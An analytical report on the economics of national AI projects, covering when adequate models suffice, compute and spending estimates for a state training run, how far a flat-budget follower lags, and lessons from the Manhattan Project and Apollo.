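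Disruption theory has a mixed record. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, surveyed experts on 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used to illustrate the theory. In 60 of them, the experts did not think the leading companies' products had exceeded what customers needed, and only seven cases fitted all four main parts of the theory. *Demystifying Disruption* tested the theory on 36 technologies in seven markets. It found that technologies that initially performed worse than existing ones rarely disrupted firms, and that established companies introduced such technologies as often as newcomers did. The leading AI labs also sell cheaper models alongside their best ones, so a national model would have to compete with both.

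*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) built on this kind of analysis to study how a lab should price its models, including against open-source rivals. In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin explained the paper's prediction that low-value users will take the cheap open model and high-value users will stay with the premium one. The lab's best response is to cut prices for users in between, who are tempted to leave or to divide their work among suppliers. *State of AI* (2026) describes a similar split on the model marketplace OpenRouter, where closed models get high-value tasks and open models get high-volume, lower-value ones.

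In this theory, a high-value user can have very valuable tasks or many tasks. An earlier version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), combines the two into one number, *w* · *s*^(1−α−β), where *w* is the value of each task, *s* is the number of tasks, and α and β measure how strongly input and output tokens improve the answer. If α and β add up to 0.5, a user with four times as many tasks counts the same as one whose tasks are each worth twice as much.

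More tokens always improve the answer in this version, though by less and less, so it has no threshold either. A bank with millions of valuable but simple documents to sort, for example, would use the cheap model under the threshold formula but would probably stay with the premium one under Smolin's prediction.

### When users attempt harder work

An adequate model can lose its users even if no rival improves. In the first example, a user whose task has a threshold above 85 picks the frontier model. A programmer who once wanted AI to finish lines of code may now want it to write whole programs, which may raise their threshold above 85.

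Better models can cause this change themselves. The experts on disruption noted that when local computer networks became faster, customers found ways to use the extra bandwidth. One expert thought that some needs might have no limit, and asked what it would mean for food to be too healthy or education too effective. Demand for medical research could well be unlimited in the same way.

However, the old tasks remain, and a model that could sort a tax office's letters last year can still sort them now. How far a country can rely on adequate models therefore depends on how much of AI's value comes from new and harder work. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, many countries have less at stake in the race for the frontier if open models and fast followers stay competitive, but if the best models extend their lead, a US-led set of technologies could become central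 to the world economy. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, agrees that many public and private tasks need only good-enough models. He still thinks the European Union needs to keep access to the best ones, because going without them will do more harm as AI improves.

### When only relative quality counts

Some uses require a model as good as someone else's. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives the example of high-frequency trading, where firms pay for enormous infrastructure to save microseconds. In cybersecurity, attackers may have access to stolen models or to open ones close to the frontier, and defenders have to keep up with them. A government also has to deal with legal challenges and regulatory filings that people write with AI, and could be overwhelmed if its own tools are much worse.

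A fixed threshold doesn't describe these cases. Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit worth $10,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its model's share of the two models' combined quality. A company using the adequate model (quality 60) against one using the frontier model (quality 90) has a 40 percent chance. Paying $25 more for the frontier model raises its chance to 50 percent, and that increase is worth $1,000. Each side would also have a 50 percent chance if both kept the adequate model, but each gains by upgrading whatever the other does.

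It is unclear how much of the economy works like this. Leicht expects AI to make business competition so intense that small differences between models could put whole national industries at a disadvantage. But a company's performance depends on more than its model, and a bakery using a slightly worse one will probably keep its customers. The argument that small differences matter is stronger for defence and cybersecurity, where opponents look for weaknesses. This is a problem for a state that wants AI mainly for its army, because military use is where an adequate model is least likely to be enough and where depending on a foreign supplier is most dangerous.

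### Small errors in long tasks

A small difference in accuracy becomes a large one when a model must carry out many steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. For a model that gets 97 percent right, the figure is only about 5 percent. A user who tried both models on short questions might hardly notice the difference.

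*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a model with accuracy *p* at each step can complete a task of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with a success rate of *s*. For a 50 percent success rate, that is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 23 steps at 97 percent.

They also ran an experiment in which models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. A short test can therefore make a cheap model look as good as an expensive one.

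The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step and that a model never corrects its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the task went on. When they put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, models made more mistakes later, although models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI agents fail at a constant rate, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He withdrew this in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* another researcher's finding that the failure rate falls the longer an agent has been working. This would help the weaker model. If the two models above still reached 50 percent at 69 and 23 steps but their failure rates fell in this way, they would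 complete 100 steps about 42 and 19 percent of the time, a much smaller gap than the 37 and 5 percent implied by a constant rate.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the data can't establish a falling failure rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1 percent chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10 percent chance. Overall, 63 percent of 10-step tasks succeed. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 39 percent of 20-step tasks would then succeed. The actual figure is 47 percent, even though the failure rate within each task never changes. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps. The gap between two models on long tasks could therefore be smaller or larger than the simple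 calculation suggests.

Checking the work helps the cheaper model a great deal. Suppose a user can spot every wrong step and let the model retry it once, with the same chance of success. The cheaper model, which gets 97 percent of steps right on the first try, then gets 99.91 percent right and completes 100 steps about 91 percent of the time, far more often than the better model without checks. This can work for code with automatic tests, but not for an email that has already gone out or legal advice that takes another lawyer a day to check.

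### What adequacy means for a national project

If a national project only needs an adequate model, its job is much easier. It can give hospitals a model that drafts discharge letters without having better researchers than Anthropic's. The project can succeed if public bodies find the model useful, its cost is reasonable and no other country can cut off access to it.

The same argument can leave the project without a purpose. A hospital that needs only an adequate model may be able to use a free open-weight model, which would also give it much of the control it wanted. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) makes this case, though its author works for a company that develops open models.

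A national model is worth only what it adds to the best alternative. Suppose the adequate model in the first example is an open one that costs $5 a month to run. A national model with the same quality and running cost adds nothing, however much the government spent on training it. If the national model instead had a quality of 75 and a running cost of $10, the user with the easy task would still choose the open model, but the user with the hard task would get $65 from the national model, compared with $60 from the frontier model and $55 from the open one. A project that aims for adequacy therefore has to beat the best open-weight model on tasks that are hard enough for the difference to matter.

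The British government considered building its own model and decided against it. *Against Comparative Advantage*, whose author worked on the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, reports that the team thought "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money. The author now worries that such advice resembles the World Bank's attitude to South Korean steel before the industry succeeded. By 1986 the Korean steelmaker POSCO was signing a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. This is a fair warning against writing off latecomers, but a national AI project would have to compete with free models, while POSCO never had to compete with free steel.

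The best remaining reason for a national project is that the supply of free models might end. Leicht is not sure that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best work once other countries depend on it, and notes that American companies find it hard to meet revenue targets while giving away impressive models. Existing copies would keep working, but they would become less useful as people attempted harder tasks. A national project could insure against this. If the supply had a 10 percent chance of ending, and its end would cost a country without its own developers $20 billion, having them would be worth about $2 billion. The government might get much of this protection for less by paying a small team to keep adapting open models.

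Leicht would keep a developer of this kind as a fallback, perhaps shared among allies, and import frontier models under long-term agreements. But a government that has paid for a second-rate model may protect it by requiring civil servants to use it or by making foreign models harder to buy. That would hurt the people who have to use it and make the project's results much harder to judge, because high usage is only evidence that a model is adequate if its users could have chosen another one.

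## Estimates of the money and computing power a state would need

A government needs a much bigger budget to build the world's best AI model than to build an adequate one. The most detailed public estimate for building the best model comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending and computing. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as heavily as it once did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. They assumed ample money and political support, and neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

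### Epoch AI's estimate for the United States

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho supposed that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years and puts all the chips it buys into one 100-day training run:

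0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × ($244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 at the start is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. Chips in a large run do only about 40 percent of the work they could in theory, hence the 0.4. The final 2 accounts for a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

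Berg and Ho compared this with the chips that American companies were likely to own anyway. By extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, they estimated hardware costs of about $230 billion a year, close to the Apollo sum, and a national stock equivalent to about 27 million H100s. They calculated that a 100-day training run on all these chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the figure would be about 1.9 × 10²⁹ with the utilisation and number format from the first calculation. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and the same size of run that Belfield projected for 2030.

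The electricity figure may be the weakest part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 GW, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They thought the country could supply it, since companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritise the project's orders. But 27 million actual H100s would draw about 34 GW at the 10,200 watts that Berg and Ho give for an eight-chip server. They reached the lower figure by assuming that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and run at 40 percent utilisation, although a chip doing 40 percent of its theoretical work can still draw most of its full power.

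Newer data also suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. At that ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 18 GW, or somewhat less with more efficient 2027 chips.

If the government merged the companies' computing and added no money, Berg and Ho would expect a gain of about a year. The largest project would have four or five times as much computing as before, and frontier training compute has been growing by about that factor each year. The gain comes only once, because after the merger the pool grows only as fast as the government buys chips.

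Berg and Ho give several reasons why their estimate could be too optimistic. The project might begin because of a war over Taiwan, which could also cut off the supply of chips. Large government orders would push up chip prices. Labs scale up through a series of trial runs, which take time, and a run 500 times larger than any in mid-2025 would need many of them. The calculation also puts every chip in the country into one run, which leaves none for experiments or serving customers.

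### What has happened since July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run that Epoch AI has identified. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 400 times that. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and if that continues from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a private lab would reach the headline figure around spring 2029. Labs publish little about their training, so larger runs may already exist.

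Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, a 100-day run on Colossus 2 would use about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 20 times as much as Grok 4's training but a twentieth of the headline figure. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about a seventh of the proposed national pool. A government that pooled the country's chips could therefore have far more computing power than any single company site at the end of 2027.

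Matching private spending has become much harder. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

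These totals include ordinary warehouses and data centres abroad, so they overstate what companies spend on AI in the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) subtracts the large technology companies' 2022 spending, adds other AI companies' investment and sorts the total by location. Its estimate for the United States is $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP, rising to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only data-centre construction, computers and networking, which came to 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Private spending has passed Apollo's 0.8 percent on both measures.

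In mid-2025, an Apollo-sized budget roughly equalled the expected cost of all American AI hardware. In 2026, it would be about $260 billion, less than half of what companies are investing in AI in the United States. Chittum (2026) also reports, in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, that Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion on all its capital projects.

Smaller countries would fall much further short of private spending. At the Apollo share, 0.8 percent of GDP, a $4 trillion economy, roughly the size of Britain's, would have $32 billion a year, less than the $34.9 billion Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and conclude that states with little AI capability of their own can't train frontier models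 at the leaders' pace.

### How much of the money goes to training

Only a small part of private AI investment pays for the final training of frontier models. A leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At $500 million each, $581 billion in investment would pay for more than 1,000 runs. The companies' headline spending figures don't show how much of the rest is spent on serving customers.

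Most of the computing power that labs buy for themselves goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy some of what others have found. A state that budgeted only for one large training run would therefore leave out most of the cost of learning how to carry it out.

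The private build-up could still slow. The four big companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after it reported its results. If investors forced these companies to cut back, a state that kept spending would fall behind more slowly.

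### How far behind a flat budget leaves a follower

A simple formula shows how much the leader's growth matters. Suppose the leader spends *B* on training in year 0 and multiplies that by *s* each year. A dollar buys *h* times as much computing each year, and better algorithms and data make each operation worth *a* times as much. The leader's effective compute after *t* years is then

*B* · (*s* · *h* · *a*)ᵗ

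A follower starts with a fraction *f* of the leader's budget and never increases it. It benefits from the same chips and methods, so its effective compute is

*f* · *B* · (*h* · *a*)ᵗ

The lag *L* is the number of years since the leader was where the follower is now. Setting the leader's effective compute at time *t* − *L* equal to the follower's at time *t* and taking natural logarithms gives

*L* = (*t* · ln *s* − ln *f*) / ln(*s* · *h* · *a*)

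For example, if a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget (*f* = 0.1), and *s* = 3, *h* = 1.35 and *a* = 2.8, the lag at the start is 2.30 / 2.43 years, or about 11 months. After two years it is 4.50 / 2.43 years, or about 22 months, even though the follower has provided all the funding it promised.

Newer estimates are available for all three rates. Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The product of the two, 5.2, fits the fivefold growth in training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year for investment, 1.5-fold for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms.

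The value of *a* is far less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls, which is the measure relevant to a follower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though its author says the estimate might change from day to day.

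The table shows the lag in months for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget and keeps its own budget flat.

| Rates | *s* | *h* | *a* | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 3 | 1.35 | 2.8 | 11 | 22 | 39 |
| Slower growth in spending | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 11 | 21 | 34 |
| Newest, best guess for *a* | 3.5 | 1.49 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 26 |
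| Newest, low *a* | 3.5 | 1.49 | 2 | 12 | 25 | 44 |
| Newest, high *a* | 3.5 | 1.49 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Best guess, but leader's spending grows 40 percent a year | 1.4 | 1.49 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 16 |

When algorithms improve quickly, the leader passes through each level of capability sooner, so the same gap in computing power amounts to a shorter lag. The lag still grows in every row, by ln *s* / ln(*s* · *h* · *a*) years for each extra year, or nearly four months with the newest rates and the best guess for *a*.

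The last row probably best reflects the long run. Training costs can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year if the big technology companies' total spending grows by about 40 percent, as Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027 implies. Training can take a growing share of that spending for a while, but not indefinitely.

### Steady funding and growing funding

To keep its lag from growing, a follower has to increase its budget as fast as the leader does. If its spending grows by a factor *g* each year, ln *s* in the formula becomes ln *s* − ln *g*, and the lag stays constant only when *g* equals *s*. A project that begins with $10 billion a year would then need $35 billion in the second year, $123 billion in the third and $429 billion in the fourth, which few legislatures would agree to. Growth of 5 percent a year, which many agencies would consider generous, shortens the 26-month lag after five years by less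 than a month.

A large flat budget can put a state ahead for a time. When *f* is above 1, the lag starts out negative, meaning the state leads, and reaches zero after ln *f* / ln *s* years. A project with four times the leader's budget would lose its lead after about 13 months if the leader's spending grew 3.5-fold a year, or after about four years if it grew by 40 percent a year. The United States could afford such a project, since an Apollo-sized budget is nearly four times Anthropic's operating expenses at their third-quarter rate.

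### If methods don't leak

The formula assumes, probably wrongly, that the follower gets every improvement in algorithms and data as soon as the leader has it. According to Epoch AI, academics took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. With the newest rates and *a* = 10, getting methods seven months late adds about four months to the follower's lag.

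Secret methods appear to matter less for frontier models than for smaller ones. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, from progress shared across the field and from the particular developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, while shared progress over the whole period increased efficiency by a factor of 7.5.

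The factor of 61 may partly reflect how well a developer's training data suited this test, because the study gives Microsoft 60.5 and the much-admired DeepSeek only 2.3. If the general pattern is right, a state trying to reach the frontier mainly needs chips, while one trying to train a good small model cheaply depends more on hiring people who know how, which makes the smaller project harder than its budget suggests.

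A small follower may also gain less from the methods it does know. Researchers have credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales and finds that much of the rest depends on training with a lot of compute. If so, the follower's *a* is smaller than the leader's, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

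A follower can ask a frontier model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this might reduce the compute needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. A fivefold reduction would cut the starting lag from seven months to about two. Distillation is mostly useful for catching up, because a leader can restrict access to its best models, and copied models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere.

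Experience so far fits the formula fairly well. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, on an index of test scores compiled by Epoch AI. With the best guess for *a*, the formula also gives a starting lag of seven months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. The exact match is partly luck, because *a* is so uncertain and the Chinese labs have not kept their budgets flat.

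A constant *a* may not be realistic either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI that helps with AI research could keep progress accelerating without more chips or researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains affected the result more than all the other inputs combined. Such a speed-up could raise the leading lab's *a* above the follower's.

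### Why last year's capability gets cheap

The same progress that keeps a project with a flat budget behind also makes older results cheap to reproduce. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer get more performance from its existing budget. The leader also benefits from the performance effect, so a capability can spread widely without anyone catching up to the leader.

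The cost of training a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of *h* · *a* each year. With the best guess for *a*, that factor is about 15, so a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $67 million in one year and $4.5 million in two. With *a* = 2, it would cost $336 million in one year and $113 million in two. Over the same two years, the cost of the leader's run would grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, from $1 billion to more than $12 billion.

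Using AI at a given level of capability also gets cheaper over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined test results with past prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data, and the rest to better chips and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose three- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and produced more text while working out an answer.

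A state with a flat budget therefore gets a much better model every year, and can soon afford one it could not afford the year before, but customers may not pay to use it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, where developers can easily switch models. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. Its revenue fell much less than its share because the market was growing about twelvefold a year.

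The speed of the decline varied greatly by task. Frontier models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but their share of translation did not decline. A national model that arrives a year late would probably attract few programmers, but a translation service could still use it.

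## Manhattan, Apollo and counts of who controlled past inventions

People who want a national AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. The original Manhattan Project and Apollo show that a state can meet very hard goals in under a decade. But they ran on short bursts of money rather than decades of steady funding, and no company was trying to sell a rival atomic bomb or Moon landing, so they don't show that a state can beat private firms.

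### How the money rose and fell

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, compared with an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Few politicians could object to the overrun because few knew about the project. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, with little idea of what it would pay for.

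The Manhattan Project had no long-term promise of money. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3*, Nichols, one of the project's senior officers, said that managers normally kept enough to cover their existing commitments and the cost of shutting down. They never asked at the start for enough to finish. An AI project could do the same by keeping enough money in reserve to pay cancellation fees. That would reassure suppliers who fear the government will abandon them, without obliging anyone to complete a failing project.

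Apollo's budget also rose and fell quickly. Dreier reconstructed it from NASA's budget documents in *A new accounting for Apollo*. Spending grew from $299 million in the 1961 fiscal year to $3.4 billion in 1967, then fell to $2.5 billion in 1969, the year of the first landing, and to $180 million in 1973. The total was $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, because the expensive development work came first.

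A project couldn't follow this path and stay at the frontier of AI, because after its first success it would have to keep raising its spending as the leading labs raised theirs.

Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has had steadier funding than Apollo. Dreier (2026) shows in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that it has received an average of about $6 billion a year since 2017, compared with about $42 billion at Apollo's peak in today's money. For most of that time, its budget stayed about the same whatever problems it faced. NASA plans the first Artemis landing for 2028, 11 years after the programme began, while Apollo took eight years. Dreier thinks Apollo's early surge of money mattered because it let engineers work on many hard problems at once. Artemis also has different aims, including a lunar base, so the comparison is only a rough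 guide to the effects of flat funding.

### What the contractors did

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. The project spent $1.89 billion through 1945, of which $1.19 billion went to the Oak Ridge site, which enriched uranium, and $390 million to the Hanford plutonium works, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received only 4 percent. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. He adds that Germany's scientists were not very far behind in theory, but Germany never came close to building the factories.

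AI also needs buildings, electricity and specialised equipment. This similarity helps the case for a state project if computing power explains most of the performance of frontier models.

The Manhattan Project also paid for several methods at once because nobody knew which would work well enough. It built three plants that enriched uranium in different ways, and it made plutonium as a second fuel. This is a precedent for funding rival teams inside a single AI project.

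The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford. It was reluctant at first. After a week reviewing the research, its engineers concluded that regular production might begin in 1945 if everything went well, but that the odds were poor. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, DuPont took the job for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, because people had accused it of profiteering after the First World War. The government received all the patents and agreed to cover any losses. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control, and the physicists who had begun the work took a subordinate role.

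DuPont had never wanted to remain in the atomic weapons business, and it left Hanford in 1946 even though the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay. A leading AI lab, by contrast, already sells the product the government wants, so accepting DuPont's terms would mean giving up its main business.

Apollo depended on companies even more. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, often said that 90 to 95 percent of its Apollo work took place outside government, according to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*. Contractors had 36,500 employees on the programme in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966.

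Grumman, an aircraft maker, built the lunar module, which carried astronauts to the moon's surface. Its first contract covered its costs plus a fixed fee, for a total of $385 million, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. Annual spending rose from $135 million in fiscal 1964 to an estimated $350 million in 1966. NASA responded by switching Grumman to a contract with rewards for meeting targets and penalties for missing them. The module eventually cost $2.4 billion. Grumman passed about 55 percent of its money to subcontractors, according to *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (Erickson, 2019).

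NASA kept strong technical centres to judge its contractors' work, but this didn't always work. In 1965 Sam Phillips, the director of Apollo, sharply criticised North American Aviation, which was building the main spacecraft, in a report. Lambright describes how the warning grew weaker as it passed up through NASA's management, so Webb did not learn of the report until after a fire in the spacecraft killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. Investigators blamed both NASA and North American for careless engineering.

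An AI project that hired private labs would need officials who could spot such problems. These officials may be harder to find than rocket engineers were, since most people who have trained frontier models work for the labs.

### One customer and a goal anyone could check

The government was the only customer for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each had a single goal, and success was easy to see. The bomb would either explode or not, and millions of people watched the Moon landing on television. The Federation of American Scientists argues that successful projects of this kind need both a clear goal and a clear route to it.

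Stine compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with federal research on energy technology, which Congress expanded after the 1973 oil crisis. Her figures are in 2008 dollars.

| | Total cost | Years | Average per year | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy technology | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.1% |

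Stine used an older, lower figure for Apollo's cost, and Dreier's figure would raise the total to about $130 billion. Stine's 0.4 percent also covers only Apollo, while Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent covers all of NASA.

The energy programme cost nearly as much as Apollo but lasted much longer, so it had less money each year. People have generally considered it less successful. Stine names two other differences. The programme was supposed to make energy more diverse, commercially viable and better for the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Its results also had to attract private buyers, while Apollo's did not.

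An AI project for a state's own needs could look quite like Apollo, because the government would be the customer and could set a test, such as sorting a tax office's letters at a given accuracy on domestic computers. A project to win the market would look more like the energy programme, since private buyers would decide whether it succeeded. If a project aimed to build the most capable model, its target would move every time a lab released a better one. AGI is a more fixed goal, but experts could argue for years about whether a system had reached it.

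### Support during the race and cuts afterwards

Fear of an enemy kept both projects going. The Manhattan Project was part of a world war, and Congress funded Apollo after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. Competition with China could give an AI project similar support, although probably weaker than in a war.

NASA had to work constantly to keep political support for Apollo. American Spacecraft describes how Webb tried, without much success, to get presidents and Congress to commit to long-term funding. He raised his cost estimates instead, so that NASA could still finish if it received less than it asked for. NASA also placed its big contracts early and built its new spacecraft centre near Houston, the home of the congressman in charge of its budget. These decisions had technical justifications, but they also gave many politicians a reason to defend the programme. An AI project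 could protect itself in the same way, but it might then choose data centre sites to win votes rather than to get cheap power.

Cuts to Apollo began before the first Moon landing. By 1965 the Vietnam War and new social programmes were straining the federal budget, and President Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him to contain spending on space, according to NASA. After the landing, a budget revision under President Nixon slowed the programme from five launches a year to three. The revision was also expected to cut the workforce at Kennedy Space Center from 23,500 to 18,500 by June 1970, according to *Moonport*. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. NASA stated in its next budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

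The Manhattan Project also ended soon after it succeeded, although a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its plants and kept making weapons. Unlike the achievement of a Moon landing, an AI lead disappears within months when funding stops, so a legislature that ended funding after the first success would lose most of what it had paid for.

### The case for Apollo as the model

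Chessen and Martell think an AI project should copy Apollo, mainly because people need to trust AI before they will use it. They point to nuclear power, which lost the public's trust although, by their count, it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They expect a secret military AI project to raise similar suspicions and to put too much power in a few hands. Apollo, by contrast, was public and civilian. It paid for scholarships and developed guidance and propulsion technology that had both civilian and military uses.

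They also want the programme to fund work that the market neglects, including research into alternatives to today's dominant model designs, safety research, and data on how experts solve real problems. Local advisers would help small businesses use AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. The government could do all of this without building a better model than the labs, so these proposals are more a case for supporting AI than for competing with its developers.

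Their last argument is that a secret project could start a military race with China, which the United States might lose because AI needs a lot of electricity and China is expanding its power generation five times as fast. They favor presenting AI as a peaceful scientific effort instead.

Apollo's history complicates this argument because the programme was itself part of a race. When President Kennedy suggested in 1963 that the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate in space, critics in Congress tried to cut NASA's budget. The budget still grew that year, but by much less than NASA had requested. A peaceful AI programme might be safer than a secret one but still fail to get funding on Apollo's scale.

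Informed people disagree about which model a government would choose. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought that if a government-led project won, there was a 54 percent chance it would be under civilian control and a 46 percent chance the military or intelligence agencies would run it.

### How often the US government has controlled important inventions

Manhattan and Apollo are only two cases, and people remember them because they worked. For a more systematic view, one researcher counted how many important technologies the US government had controlled when they were developed, using 27.5 cases from 1880 to 2023 that Anderson-Samways had collected. The cases included technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious projects that a scientific field had completed, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

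"Control" meant that the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A joint project with companies could qualify, but ordinary regulation did not. Where several groups developed a technology, the government could get partial credit. It received 0.33 for the electronic computer, for example, compared with 1 for the first synthetic virus and 0 for the laser.

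| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
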